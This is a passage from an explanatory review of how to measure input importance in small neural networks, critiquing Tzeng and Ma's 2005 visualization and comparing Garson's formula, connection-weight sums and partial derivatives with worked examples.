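Garson's formula doesn't use the data, so Tzeng and Ma changed it to account for the selected data points. They observed that an input with small values needs a larger weight to have the same influence as one with large values, as in the earlier example of incomes. They divided each weight from an input by that input's mean.

Their reasoning seems to call for multiplication instead. Suppose two inputs connect to the same hidden node. Input A has a weight of 10 and a mean of 0.1, and input B has a weight of 1 and a mean of 1. On average, each adds 1 to the hidden node's total, so they should be rated equally important.

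| Calculation | Input A | Input B | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight alone | 10 | 1 | 91% and 9% |
| Weight multiplied by mean | 1 | 1 | 50% and 50% |
| Weight divided by mean | 100 | 1 | 99% and 1% |

Dividing by the mean makes the original problem worse. Division is also undefined for an input whose mean is 0, such as a word that appears in none of the selected emails, and it could give a very rare word an enormous score. Multiplying by the mean gives the absent word an importance of 0, which is reasonable because the word adds nothing to any hidden node.

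A later paper, *Visual Neural Decomposition to Explain Multivariate Data Sets* (2020), does multiply weights by average input values to rank the inputs to each hidden node. It points out that a high positive weight is less important if the input's average is close to zero. For inputs with positive weights, it uses the average over the cases in which the hidden node is contributing to the output.

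Division would make sense if the program had divided every input by its mean before training, because dividing the weight by the same mean would convert it back to the input's original units. But Tzeng and Ma do not describe this step, and weights in original units would again depend on the choice of units. A simpler explanation is that they wrote "divide" where the program multiplied.

Multiplying by the mean also has a weakness, because it measures how much an input adds to a hidden node, not how much it helps to separate the classes. A word that appears in every email could get a high score even though it can't help tell spam from other email. Whether the program multiplied or divided, the outgoing weights would still cancel in the printed formula, because the mean changes only the incoming weights.

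### The size of a hidden node

Tzeng and Ma also wanted to show how much each hidden node contributes, so that a user could remove the ones the network does not need. They fed the mean of every input into the network and calculated each hidden node's activation:

Hⱼ = f(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ × Meanᵢ)

Tzeng and Ma size each hidden node by its percentage of the total activation of all the hidden nodes. They justify this by stating that the output equals the sum of the hidden nodes after a sigmoid. That is true only if every outgoing weight is 1, because their equation for the output first multiplies each hidden node's value by its outgoing weight.

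In the two-input network from before, the size of a hidden node's circle would not show how much the node affects the output. If both inputs have a mean of 1, each hidden node receives a total of 5 and has an activation of 0.993, so the program would draw both as circles of the same size. But the first node adds only 0.1 to the output's total, and the second adds almost 5. Removing the first would lower the output from 0.994 to 0.993, while removing the second would lower it to 0.525.

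Activation is also an odd measure of contribution for nodes that contribute little. With no bias, a hidden node that receives nothing from any input has an activation of f(0) = 0.5. The program would draw it at about half the size of a fully active node, even though its value is the same for every data point and so can't help distinguish them.

Kingston and colleagues had already adapted Garson's formula to hidden nodes in a way that keeps the outgoing weights. They divide each contribution by the input's total over all the hidden nodes, rather than by the hidden node's total over all the inputs, as Garson does. The contributions in each total now have different outgoing weights, so the weights don't cancel. In the example, the first hidden node gets an importance of about 4% and the second about 96%.

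*Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017), which also draws on Garson's algorithm, points out that a hidden node can't contribute to the output through a path with zero weight. It scores each hidden node by the weights on the paths from it to the output, and proves that this score is an upper limit on how fast the output can change with the node's value.

Mak and Blanning also account for how strongly the hidden node responds to its inputs, which both of these scores leave out. They multiply the two weights on each path by the average of Hⱼ(1 − Hⱼ), the slope of the sigmoid, over the training examples. The slope is close to 0 when a node is almost fully on or off. At an activation of 0.993 it is only about 0.007, so in the example a small change in either input would barely affect the hidden nodes, even though their weights are large.

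Tzeng and Ma's program may have included the outgoing weights here too. But even the printed rule works for a node with an activation near 0. Such a node adds almost nothing to the output unless its outgoing weight is very large, so a very small circle is usually safe to remove for the selected data. The same node might be fully on for a different set of emails or another part of the scan, so a user would have to check those before deleting it.

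## What did the 2005 pictures reveal about brain scans and spam, and how strong is the evidence?

Tzeng and Ma tried their program on two problems, finding materials in an MRI scan of a head and filtering spam. Because their published formulas can give misleading scores, their findings are most convincing where evidence other than the diagram supports them. They had such evidence for several findings about the scan but published none for the spam filter.

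### Three networks for one scan

Tzeng and Ma trained separate networks to find the whole head, the boundaries between materials, and the brain.

| Task | Inputs supplied | Shown as important | Shown as minor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole head | Brightness, gradient, position | Brightness | Gradient, position |
| Boundaries | Brightness, gradient, neighbours, position | Gradient, neighbours | Brightness, position |
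| Brain | Brightness, gradient, neighbours, position | Neighbours, position | Brightness, gradient |

The result for the head agrees with an older method. To choose what to display, users of medical scans usually set a transfer function, a curve that determines each voxel's opacity from its brightness alone. Such a curve separates the head easily, so a network doing the same job needs little information besides brightness.

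Tzeng and Ma defined the boundaries as the regions where the gradient is high, so a diagram that showed the gradient as unimportant would have been suspect. The result is a reasonable test of the diagram, but they learned nothing new about the scan from it.

They also used the boundary network to test the sizes of the hidden nodes in the diagram. After training, they removed four nodes that the diagram showed as less important. Classifying the scan then took 15% less computation, and the result changed by only about 0.5%. Tzeng and colleagues needed up to nine seconds to classify a scan of 256 × 256 × 256 voxels in software, using a network with eight hidden nodes. A 15% saving there would be at most a little over a second.

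This was a real intervention on a trained network, but it lacked a control. Tzeng and Ma do not report removing four large nodes, or four chosen at random. If removing any four nodes would have had so little effect, the sizes of the circles did not show which nodes mattered. They also measured the change from the network's original output, which doesn't show whether the classification became better or worse.

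Tzeng and Ma also probed individual voxels in the brain scan. At a voxel in the lower left of a slice, outside the brain, position and brightness were the main factors. At a voxel inside the brain, almost every input except the gradient contributed. Brightness appeared to matter at both voxels, yet it had no visible lines in the diagram that the table summarizes. Tzeng and Ma do not discuss this discrepancy, which may have arisen because the networks differed in size or because the two rules for line width gave different results.

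### The error curves

The brain network in the table had 20 hidden nodes, and the threshold hid every line from brightness and gradient. To check whether the network needed these two inputs, Tzeng and Ma trained networks on different combinations of inputs and plotted each network's mean square error (the average squared difference between the output and the desired answer) as training went on.

| Inputs | Error |
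|---|---|
| Brightness, gradient | High, and stopped falling |
| Brightness, gradient, neighbours | Lower, but still relatively high |
| Neighbours, position | Similar to using all inputs |
| Gradient, neighbours, position | Similar to using all inputs |
| All inputs | Low |

The error curves are the strongest evidence in the paper, because they do not depend on any formula for importance. As the diagram suggested, a network without brightness and gradient learned about as well as one with all the inputs. Leaving out these two inputs would reduce the weights into the 20 hidden nodes from 220 to 180. Adding position to the other inputs lowered the error, which supports its importance.

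The evidence for the neighbours is less complete. They helped when the network's only other inputs were brightness and gradient, but Tzeng and Ma show no curve for brightness, gradient and position together, so a reader can't tell whether the neighbours still help once the network also has each voxel's position.

The curves also measure error on the training voxels, so it is hard to judge how useful position is as an input. A network that receives x, y and z can learn roughly where the brain lies in this one scan. Tzeng and colleagues warn that position is often specific to a data set. They left it out when they trained a network to find a tumour, and that network then found a tumour at a different location in another scan. Tzeng and Ma don't report error rates for a second head, which would have shown how much position still helped on a new scan.

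### Redundant inputs

The 11 inputs overlap, because a program can calculate the gradient magnitude from the six neighbours. It takes half the difference between the two neighbours along each axis, squares the three results, adds them and takes the square root. For example, if the left and right neighbours have values of 40 and 100, the front and back ones 30 and 110, and the upper and lower ones are equal, the half-differences are 30, 40 and 0, so the gradient magnitude is 50. In a smooth region, the neighbours' average is also close to the voxel's own brightness, though the neighbours do not determine it exactly.

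Tzeng and colleagues knew the gradient was redundant. They included it because earlier research had found that redundant but relevant inputs can improve learning, and in their experience it reduced training time and the number of painted voxels needed.

This redundancy limits what the error curves can show. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* that removing a variable and retraining will not change a model's performance if correlated variables remain. The network trained without the gradient could get the same information from the neighbours, so its low error shows only that the gradient was dispensable. The network in the diagram could still have relied on the gradient heavily.

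The weights are equally ambiguous. Suppose inputs A and B always have the same value. A hidden node receives the same total whether its weights are 4 for A and 0 for B, 0 for A and 4 for B, or 2 for each. The three networks produce identical outputs on all the data, but A's share of importance is 100% in the first, 0% in the second and 50% in the third. Because all three fit the data equally well, which one training produces may depend on the random starting weights.

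To measure how much such rankings change, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, trained 20 neural networks on breast-cancer data with 30 measurements per case. They ranked the measurements for each network by attribution scores, which divide a prediction among the inputs. Of the 435 pairs of measurements, 380 (87%) swapped order in more than 10% of the comparisons between networks. "Worst perimeter" and "worst area", which have a correlation of 0.98, swapped in 40% of the comparisons. Recalculating the scores for a single network never swapped this pair, so the scoring method was not the cause. Some swaps probably came from differences in the data, because each network had its own split into training and test cases.

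Correlation alone was not enough to make a ranking unstable. In the same data, Caraker and colleagues found that two measurements with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance swapped ranks in only 2% of comparisons between tree-based models. They also proved that when equally good models rank a pair in opposite orders, no single ranking can order every pair and agree with every model. They propose averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where the average does not separate two inputs.

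Tzeng and Ma do not report retraining the brain network from different starting weights and drawing it again, but they did notice that its size affected which inputs were important. With few hidden nodes, brightness and gradient were more important than the neighbours. In a larger network, the neighbours became more important. Tzeng and Ma's explanation is that a small network can't learn complex relationships and needs direct clues, while a larger one can work out the gradient, texture and local range of values from the neighbours.

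The number of hidden nodes needed makes this plausible. A sigmoid node can only rise or only fall as the difference between two neighbours increases, but the gradient has to be large whether the scan gets brighter to the left or to the right. The simplest solution uses two hidden nodes per axis, one for each direction, or six for the three axes. *A Novel Interface for Higher-Dimensional Classification of Volume Data* (Tzeng, Lum and Ma, 2003) describes a program that ran on a graphics card and allowed the network at most eight hidden nodes. This solution would use six of them to compute a number that the program could supply directly.

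Tzeng and Ma don't give the sizes of the networks they compared or error curves for a small one, so their explanation remains a hypothesis. But if an input's importance changes when someone adds hidden nodes, that importance can't be a property of the brain, which stayed the same. The diagram shows how much one trained network happened to rely on each of several overlapping inputs.

Whether that is a fault depends on what the user wants to know. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with a model that predicts deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. One scoring method gives body mass index no importance because the model never receives it, while another gives it some because it is correlated with inputs the model does receive. Chen and colleagues recommend the first method for someone refused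 a loan, who needs to know what the bank's model used, and the second for a biologist looking for genes that affect a disease.

Tzeng and Ma's importance scores come from the network's own weights, so they are closer to the first kind and can help a user decide which inputs to remove. Tzeng and Ma also hoped that users would learn about complex relationships in the data. A small node is weak evidence for that purpose, because its input may carry a lot of information that the network already gets from other inputs.

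### The spam filter

Tzeng and Ma trained the spam filter, with its 82 inputs and 100 hidden nodes, on 400 emails, of which 117 were spam, and set aside another 200, of which 61 were spam. They then drew the network for a subset of the training spam and picked out five words:

| Word | Appearance | Tzeng and Ma's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| free | Large node | Important for telling spam from other email |
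| need | Large node | Important for telling spam from other email |
| http | Red, smaller than "free" and "need" | In almost all the spam, but common in other email too |
| information | Very small node | About equally frequent in spam and other email |
| problem | Medium-sized green node | Absent from most of the spam |

These interpretations are believable, but the picture can't confirm them because it shows how often a word occurs in the selected spam but not in ordinary email. The explanations for "http" and "information" both depend on how common those words are in ordinary email, and Tzeng and Ma do not publish those counts.

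The method as printed divides by the mean, which favours rare words, and this could also explain some of the node sizes. "Http" could have a smaller node than "free" just because it appears in almost every spam message, and "problem" could have a medium-sized node because it is rare. The diagram also doesn't show whether "problem" counts for or against an email being spam.

Tzeng and Ma could have tested the importance of "free" by removing it and measuring the change in error, but they published neither error curves for this network nor its accuracy on the 200 test emails. A filter that accepted every email would have classified 139 of them correctly (69.5%), so a score that looked respectable might have meant little. The network also had 8,300 weights, more than 20 for every training email, so it could easily have memorized accidental patterns. If it did, the large nodes may reflect peculiarities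 of those 400 emails.

### Parallel coordinates and the missing slices

Two further views are about the network's mistakes and gaps. One uses parallel coordinates, Inselberg's (1985) method for drawing points with any number of coordinates on a flat page. He drew the axes parallel and evenly spaced instead of at right angles. Each point becomes a zigzag line that crosses each axis at the point's value on that axis.

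Tzeng and Ma's plot for the brain network has axes for brightness, gradient, x, y, z and the output. A voxel with values of 0.6, 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 and an output of 0.5 would appear as a line crossing the six axes at those heights. The first of two versions shows the painted training voxels with their desired outputs, in red for brain and light blue for everything else. The second shows the trained network's outputs for the whole scan, with dark blue for voxels that it could not classify clearly.

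The dark blue lines all crossed the z axis near the top, where the training plot had no lines. The user had painted only slices with low z values, so the network had no examples from the other end of the head. The obvious remedy was to paint some slices with high z values and train again.

This is the most useful result from the pictures, because it connects a symptom with a likely cause and suggests a specific fix. A table of weights would not have revealed the problem. Someone who already suspected it could have checked the range of z in the training data, but the plot could reveal it without any prior suspicion. Tzeng and Ma do not say whether they added the samples or the network improved, so the diagnosis is plausible but untested.

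The plot also becomes crowded quickly. The head scan that Tzeng, Lum and Ma used in 2003 had 128 voxels along each side, or about 2.1 million in all. One line per voxel would cover most of the page, and later lines would hide earlier ones.

### Uncertain voxels and a false layer

The other view shows uncertainty on the scan itself. It colours each voxel in a slice much as the diagram colours its output node, with green or yellow for an uncertain classification. The user can see the uncertain regions and paint more examples there. Tzeng and colleagues give an example from early in training, when a user had painted only brain and empty space. The brain appeared pink, while the rest of the head, for which the network had no examples, ranged from red to green.

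In three dimensions, the same colours falsely showed uncertainty at the brain's surface. A renderer fills the space between voxels by interpolation, which blends the values on either side. Suppose a voxel at the edge of the brain has an output of 0.98 and the one next to it, outside the brain, has 0.02. The network is confident about both, but the blended value halfway between them is 0.5, which is shown in the colour for maximum uncertainty. This happened all over the surface, so a thin green and yellow layer covered the whole brain.

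Tzeng and Ma removed this false layer by separating colour from opacity. For each point near the surface, the program still takes the opacity from the blended value, but it takes the colour from one voxel deeper inside the brain, in the direction opposite to the surface normal (the line perpendicular to the surface). The colour there reflects the network's output. The regions that remain green or yellow after this correction are ones that the network classified poorly.

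The correction may also hide some real uncertainty. If the network's classification is uncertain only for the outermost voxels of the brain, the program will often skip them and use the colour of the more certain voxels beneath. Mistakes are likely at edges, so a careful user would still check the individual slices, where Tzeng and Ma's original colouring is still available.

Neither this view nor the parallel coordinates can reveal wrong outputs that are close to 0 or 1, because both highlight only middling outputs. The missing slices could cause such mistakes. Suppose a hidden node receives a total input of 10z − 5, and the training voxels have z values between 0 and 0.4. The node's activation never exceeds 0.27 in training, but at a z of 0.9 it reaches 0.98. No training example has corrected the node's effect on the output at that activation, so the output may be middling and appear in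 dark blue, or it may equally be close to 0 or 1 and look like a voxel that the network classified well.

Tzeng and colleagues' tumour network may be an example. Along with the tumour, it picked out some blood vessels and small pieces of skull. Tzeng and colleagues do not report the network's outputs for those voxels, but the outputs were high enough for the renderer to display the voxels. A viewer who knows what a head looks like can recognize them as mistakes.

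### The authors as users

Tzeng and Ma do not describe anyone else using the program. They knew what each colour and width meant, and for the head and the boundaries they could predict what the diagram should show. A doctor or an email administrator would have started without that knowledge. The paper includes no user study, so it has no evidence on whether such a person would have noticed the missing slices or misread the size of a node.

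Tzeng and Ma concede in their conclusion that "the visualization cannot explain the learning", but maintain that it gives users pointers for improving how they apply a network. The visualization has this limit because its diagrams show a network after training has finished and, unlike Wejchert and Tesauro's animations, do not show how the weights reached their final values. The error curves follow training from start to finish, but they show only how well a network was doing, not which weights were changing or why.

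## Can an input's importance be read from the connection weights?

When Tzeng and Ma chose Garson's formula to size the nodes in their diagrams, ecologists were already arguing about whether it worked. The main alternative was the connection-weight sum, which keeps the signs of the weights, while Garson's formula drops them. Each measure has done better than the other in a published comparison. Either one can be badly wrong, because both leave out information that a network's output depends on.

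### The connection-weight sum

Olden and Jackson proposed the sum in 2002. It multiplies the two weights on each path from an input to the output, then adds up the products:

CWᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × wⱼₒ

If an input has one path with weights of 3 and 2 and another with weights of 1 and −4, multiplying the weights along each path and adding the products gives 6 − 4 = 2. A positive sum should mean that raising the input raises the output, and a larger sum should mean a stronger effect. Kingston and colleagues explain that the signs matter because paths that work against each other should make an input less important, but using absolute values makes it appear more important.

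For a network without sigmoids, the sum is exactly right. Mendez, Broadhurst and Reinke (2020), in *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks*, show that such a network reduces to a linear regression whose coefficients are the connection-weight sums. Garson's formula can fail even in this simple case. Take two invented networks without sigmoids or biases, in which both hidden nodes connect to the output with weight 1:

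| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from input A to the hidden nodes | 1 and 0 | 5 and −4 |
| Weights from input B to the hidden nodes | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Output | A + 2B | A + 2B |
| Connection-weight sums of A and B | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Garson's importance of A and B | 25% and 75% | 82% and 18% |

The two networks give the same output for every input, but Garson's formula ranks B first in one and A first in the other. Both versions of the formula give these percentages because the outgoing weights are equal. In the second network, A's two paths mostly cancel, but the formula counts both in full.

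Most networks have sigmoids. But if a network's hidden nodes stay in the sigmoid's nearly straight range around zero, the network behaves almost like a linear regression, so the sums should still rank its inputs well.

### The effect of the biases

The sum can fail completely when the hidden nodes leave that range. Consider a network with one input, x, and two hidden nodes, whose output node simply adds what it receives:

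output = 2σ(3x + 3) − 2σ(3x − 3)

σ is the sigmoid, and the constants 3 and −3 are the hidden nodes' biases. When x is 0, the first node is almost fully on and the second almost fully off, so the output is about 1.81. When x is 3, both nodes are on and cancel, leaving about 0.005. When x is −3, both are off, and the output is again about 0.005. The output depends entirely on x, but the sum for x is 3 × 2 + 3 × (−2) = 0, the same problem as in the exclusive-or network.

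Absolute values fail in the opposite way. Give the network a second input, z, with its own hidden node, an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 2. Then change both biases on x's nodes to 0. Those two nodes now always have the same value and always cancel, so x has no effect at all. Garson's formula still makes x twice as important as z:

| | Biases of 3 and −3 | Both biases 0 |
|---|---|---|
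| Change in output as x goes from 0 to 3 | −1.81 | 0 |
| Change in output as z goes from 0 to 3 | +0.91 | +0.91 |
| Connection-weight sums of x and z | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 |
| Garson's importance of x and z | 67% and 33% | 67% and 33% |

Garson's formula gives the right order in the first column and the wrong one in the second, while the connection-weight sum does the reverse. The networks in the two columns have the same weights, so any formula that uses only weights must give the same answer for both and be wrong about at least one. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* notes that the sum ignores all biases and activation functions.

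*Methods for Understanding the Influence of Input Variables* (Dietl, 2018), a master's thesis that reviews the field, describes a 2006 attempt to fix this, a "general influence measure" that includes the biases. The measure works only for three-layer networks and doesn't show whether an input raises or lowers the output.

### The published comparisons

Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek compared seven methods on real data in 2003. According to Kärkkäinen's *Assessment of Feature Saliency of MLP using Analytic Sensitivity*, they used a network with ten inputs and five hidden nodes to predict the density of brown trout nests from features of the habitat. They preferred a method based on partial derivatives, the slopes of the output with respect to each input, because it gave the most information and the most stable results. According to de Oña and Garrido's *Extracting the contribution of independent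 variables in neural network models* (2014), the seven methods included Garson's formula, but the connection-weight sum was not added to the comparison until 2004.

Nobody knows how much each habitat feature matters to trout, so the comparison could show that some methods were unstable, but not which method was right. A similar test on welded aluminium also favoured partial derivatives, though Kärkkäinen cautions that both tests relied on a special data set.

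Olden and colleagues made the same objection to the trout study and repeated the comparison on simulated data, for which they had set the true relationships. They measured how closely each method's ranking of the inputs matched the true ranking. The connection-weight sum had an average similarity of 0.92, and the other methods ranged from 0.28 to 0.74. Only the sum consistently ranked every input correctly. The others identified only the first few important inputs or none. Garson's formula, the method ecologists used most, did worst.

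Olden had helped invent the winning measure, the connection-weight sum, so an independent test was desirable. Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007) provided a partial one in *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*. They tested their own method, which replaces one input at a time with random values, on simulated linear, nonlinear and correlated data. It ranked the inputs correctly on every data set and did at least as well as the sum, but they were also promoting that method.

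In *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, Fischer (2015) reached the opposite result, finding Garson's formula preferable to the connection-weight sum in every sample he simulated. He argued that most earlier comparisons had methodological flaws, which his new simulation was meant to avoid. According to Dietl, Fischer objected that earlier studies used data with linear or nearly linear relationships, treated linear regression as the correct answer for real data that might not be linear, and judged their results in different ways.

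The first of these complaints may explain much of the conflict. On nearly linear data, the connection-weight sums are close to regression coefficients, while Garson's percentages depend on how training happened to divide each coefficient among the hidden nodes. If the relationships in Olden and colleagues' data were close to linear, we would expect their result. When an input first raises the output and then lowers it, the products can cancel, as they did for x, and taking absolute values prevents this cancellation. Fischer was interested in nonlinear functions, so his samples may have included such inputs.

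The name "Garson's formula" could also have contributed, because it refers to two calculations that can rank the same inputs differently. Dietl reports that Gevrey and colleagues dropped the outgoing weights from the formula with little loss. In the version Dietl prints, dropping them would change nothing, because they cancel. If Fischer tested the version that keeps those weights and Olden and colleagues tested the one that cancels them, the two studies evaluated different measures.

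Every simulation of this kind scores a measure against the true relationships in the data, but the measure describes a network trained on that data. If the network has learned different relationships, an accurate measure will get a low score, and an inaccurate one could get a high score by luck. A direct test would compare each measure with how the network's output changes when someone changes the inputs.

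Giam and Olden, one of whom was an inventor of the connection-weight sum, replied to Fischer in the same year. They could not confirm his results. But Dietl reports that they conceded that neither measure had a theoretical basis, that the results depended heavily on the biases, and that neither was among the "entirely faithful approaches to determine variable importance in ANNs".

### The randomization test

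A sum of 2 could be large for one network and small for another, so Olden and Jackson added a statistical test. Kingston and colleagues used a variation of it:

1. Train a network on the real data and record each input's connection-weight sum.
2. Shuffle the desired outputs at random, so that they no longer have any relationship with the inputs.
3. Train a network on the shuffled data and record the sums again.
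4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Count an input as significant if its real sum is greater than 95% of its sums from the shuffled data.

Suppose an input has a real sum of 2.1. If only 20 of 1,000 networks trained on shuffled data give it a larger sum, the input is significant. If 300 do, a sum of 2.1 could easily have arisen by chance. The user removes the inputs that fail, retrains the network and repeats the test until only significant ones remain. (As printed, step 5 works only for positive sums. Kingston and colleagues' test also kept inputs with negative sums, so they presumably compared sizes.)

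The test shows whether a sum is larger than chance would produce, but not whether the sum describes the network correctly. In the network with biases of 3 and −3, x would fail the test because its sum is zero, and the user would remove an input that the output depends on. The procedure also trains only one network on the real data in each round, so the outcome may depend on that network's starting weights.

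Kingston and colleagues tried it on their artificial time series, which followed this equation:

xₜ = 0.3xₜ₋₁ − 0.6xₜ₋₄ − 0.5xₜ₋₉ + noise

The network started with five hidden nodes and 15 inputs, which were the previous 15 values of the series. One run of the procedure trained it with back-propagation, and another used shuffled complex evolution, which searches from many random starting points at once. Both runs removed all 12 unnecessary inputs and all the hidden nodes. Back-propagation needed seven rounds and shuffled complex evolution needed four.

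| Input | True coefficient | Sum after back-propagation | Sum after shuffled complex evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step back | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 4 steps back | −0.6 | −0.69 | −0.68 |
| 9 steps back | −0.5 | −0.57 | −0.56 |

The test succeeds here, but under favourable conditions. The series is linear, and a network without hidden nodes has only one weight per input, so each sum is practically a regression coefficient.

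### Two readings of one network

An earlier stage of the same procedure produced Kingston and colleagues' larger network, which had 12 unnecessary inputs but predicted as well as the simpler, correct one. Two of those unnecessary inputs, the values 12 and 13 steps back, had sums of 3.50 and 3.53, while the three inputs in the equation had sums of 0.87, −1.34 and −0.99.

Kingston and colleagues concluded that the network had learned a false relationship from the noise. If so, the error was misleading, the problem was visible in the weights, and hydrologists would have good reason to check the weights before trusting a forecast.

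The other reading is that the network learned roughly the right relationship and the sums misrepresented it. The main evidence is that the two networks' outputs nearly overlapped on a plot. If the sums were accurate, the values 12 and 13 steps back would each affect the output about 2.6 times as strongly as the most important correct input. The simpler network did not receive those values, so its output should have been visibly different.

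A hidden node that is almost always fully on could explain the large sums. Suppose an input has a weight of 3.5 into such a node, and the node has a bias of 20 and an outgoing weight of 1. This path adds 3.5 to the input's sum, but moving the input from −3 to 3 changes the output by less than 0.0001. Training would do little to correct the 3.5, because the error hardly depends on it.

The overlapping outputs make the second reading more likely, at least for the size of the two sums. The network may also have fitted some noise, since its error was slightly lower than the correct network's. Kingston and colleagues could have settled the question by changing the values 12 and 13 steps back and watching the output, but they do not report doing so.

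Some modellers now use checks of this kind as part of validating a network. *Improved validation framework and R-package for artificial neural network models* recommends testing whether a network is plausible given what is already known about the system, as well as measuring its prediction error. This is sensible advice, but a modeller who relies on a misleading measure could reject a good network or accept a bad one.

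### Scores from 50 retrained networks

De Oña and Garrido measured how much importance scores change when only the starting weights differ. Their data came from 858 surveys in which bus passengers in Granada, Spain, rated 12 aspects of the service and its overall quality. They trained 50 networks at each of 30 sizes and selected the size with the lowest average error, six hidden nodes. They then applied four methods to the 50 networks of that size: the connection-weight sum, partial derivatives, and two methods that change an input and measure the effect on the output.

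With the sum, any of the 12 aspects could have an importance anywhere between 0% and 100%, depending on the network, so a researcher who trained only one network could have published almost any ranking. For some aspects, the results varied less with the methods that change the inputs. The frequency of buses always had an importance above 70% with the profile method, which moves an input through its whole range, and above 55% with the perturb method, which adds noise to an input.

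The way the sum treats the weights explains only part of this instability. Partial derivatives, which describe how the output responds to small changes in the inputs, varied even more. The networks must therefore have differed in behaviour as well as in weights, even though de Oña and Garrido report average errors below 5% for most of them.

Their solution was to average each aspect's scores over all 50 networks. The four methods then produced similar rankings and agreed on the three most important aspects, though the percentages still differed considerably:

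| Aspect of the service | Profile | Perturb | Connection-weight sum | Partial derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Speed | 78% | 64% | 76% | 73% |
| Information | 64% | 43% | 67% | 71% |
| Proximity | 60% | 23% | 55% | 58% |
| Cleanliness | 3% | 7% | 27% | 44% |

Averaging suits a researcher studying bus passengers, but not someone who needs to understand one network, which may rely on quite different inputs from the average. De Oña and Garrido also leave it to an expert to decide which method's percentages best match expectations, but the expert can't then use those percentages as evidence that the expectations were correct.

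Mendez and colleagues report the variation instead of averaging the scores. They draw a random sample of the cases, retrain the network and recalculate the scores, typically 100 times. This gives each input a range of scores, and an input whose range includes zero has no clear direction of effect. They found that the connection-weight sums picked out similar molecules to those picked out by a standard linear method. This agreement is reassuring about the sums, but one would also expect it if the network were nearly linear.

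### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use both measures. A leukaemia study from July 2025, *Regulation of Tetraspanin CD63 in Chronic Myeloid Leukemia (CML)*, applied Garson's formula to a network that related the activity of five genes in single cells to the patients' prognosis. The researchers also plotted how the output changed with each gene, examined the explanations for 25 randomly chosen cells, and plotted the joint effect of two genes.

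*Modeling the relationship between residents' happiness and human settlement quality* (April 2026) presents Garson's method as a way to understand a network's decisions, with the advantage that it needs no additional training. This makes it quick, but without retraining a researcher can't find out how much the scores depend on the starting weights. Its printed formula also differs from both common versions, possibly because of a misprint. The formula sums the weights into only one layer over the inputs, which would score each node in that layer instead of each input.

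Fischer's result seems to have had less influence than Olden and colleagues'. Three years after Fischer's article, *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) still described the connection-weight sum as having outperformed Garson's method in various simulations. The NeuralNetTools package offers both measures, and its manual page for the sum, *olden {NeuralNetTools}* (R Documentation), cites Olden and colleagues' comparison but not Fischer's.

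A user on a forum run by SAS, a statistical software company, raised the idea of measuring importance from the weights. Wendy Czika, a SAS employee, replied that the company does not generally advise this, because completely different sets of weights can produce the same model. *Exploring machine learning strategies for predicting cardiovascular disease risk factors*, from 2024, acknowledges that no importance method is considered a gold standard, but uses the connection-weight sum and calls it reliable. Earlier research gives the paper's scores some support, since genes already linked to blood pressure ranked relatively high.

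That study used a network with several hidden layers, for which the sum is easy to calculate but harder to justify. The calculation works backwards from the weights into the output, multiplying and adding one layer at a time. *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* (2019) argues that such measures are unlikely to work well in deeper networks, because a node's outgoing weights do not reflect its importance when the node is inactive. Many deep networks use an activation function that returns 0 for every negative total, so a node with a negative total passes nothing on, however large its outgoing weights are. The sum still counts every path through that node.

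## Do gradients and attribution scores measure importance better than weights?

Weights alone do not show how strongly a hidden node responds to its inputs, but the derivative of the output with respect to an input takes this into account. It measures how fast the output rises or falls when that input increases slightly and the others stay fixed. Researchers were calculating it for neural networks in the 1990s, and many later methods for explaining image classifiers and language models are based on it.

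### Partial derivatives

Dimopoulos, Bourret and Lek give the formula for a three-layer sigmoid network in *Use of some sensitivity criteria for choosing networks with good generalization ability*, from 1995. The slope for input i is:

O(1 − O) × Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × Hⱼ(1 − Hⱼ) × vⱼ

Here vⱼ is the weight from hidden node j to the output. Without the sigmoid slopes O(1 − O) and Hⱼ(1 − Hⱼ), this would be the connection-weight sum.

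Those factors can reverse the answer. In the network worked by hand earlier, input 1 has weights of 4 and 1 into two hidden nodes, whose outgoing weights are 2 and −3. When input 1 is 1 and input 2 is 0.5, the hidden nodes are at 0.953 and 0.269 and the output is 0.750. The slope for input 1 is then:

0.188 × (4 × 0.045 × 2 − 1 × 0.197 × 3) = −0.04

Raising input 1 from 1 to 1.1 lowers the output from 0.750 to 0.744, although the positive connection-weight sum (8 − 3 = 5) suggests that the output should rise. The output falls because the first hidden node is almost fully on and hardly responds any more.

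The derivative with respect to x can also differ between the two networks with the same weights but different biases. At x = 1, it is −1.49 in the network with biases of 3 and −3, and 0 in the network where x has no effect.

Each slope describes a single case, so a ranking for a whole data set has to combine many of them. *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2020) calculates the mean, standard deviation and root mean square of the slopes. In the network with biases of 3 and −3, the slopes at x = −1, 0 and 1 are 1.49, 0 and −1.49. Their mean is 0, which would make x look irrelevant, but their root mean square is 1.21.

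Tzeng and Ma cite a 1999 study, *Neural network models to study relationships between lead concentration in grasses*, that ranked inputs in a similar way. Dimopoulos, Chronopoulos and colleagues trained a network on grass from 30 places in Athens. Distance to the nearest street ranked first, followed by traffic volume, vegetation density, wind speed, building height and vegetation height. This order is plausible if the lead came from car exhaust, but its plausibility does not show that the network relied on the inputs in that order. Tzeng and Ma mention that derivatives have a sign, unlike the scores from Garson's formula, but do not explain why they adapted Garson's formula instead.

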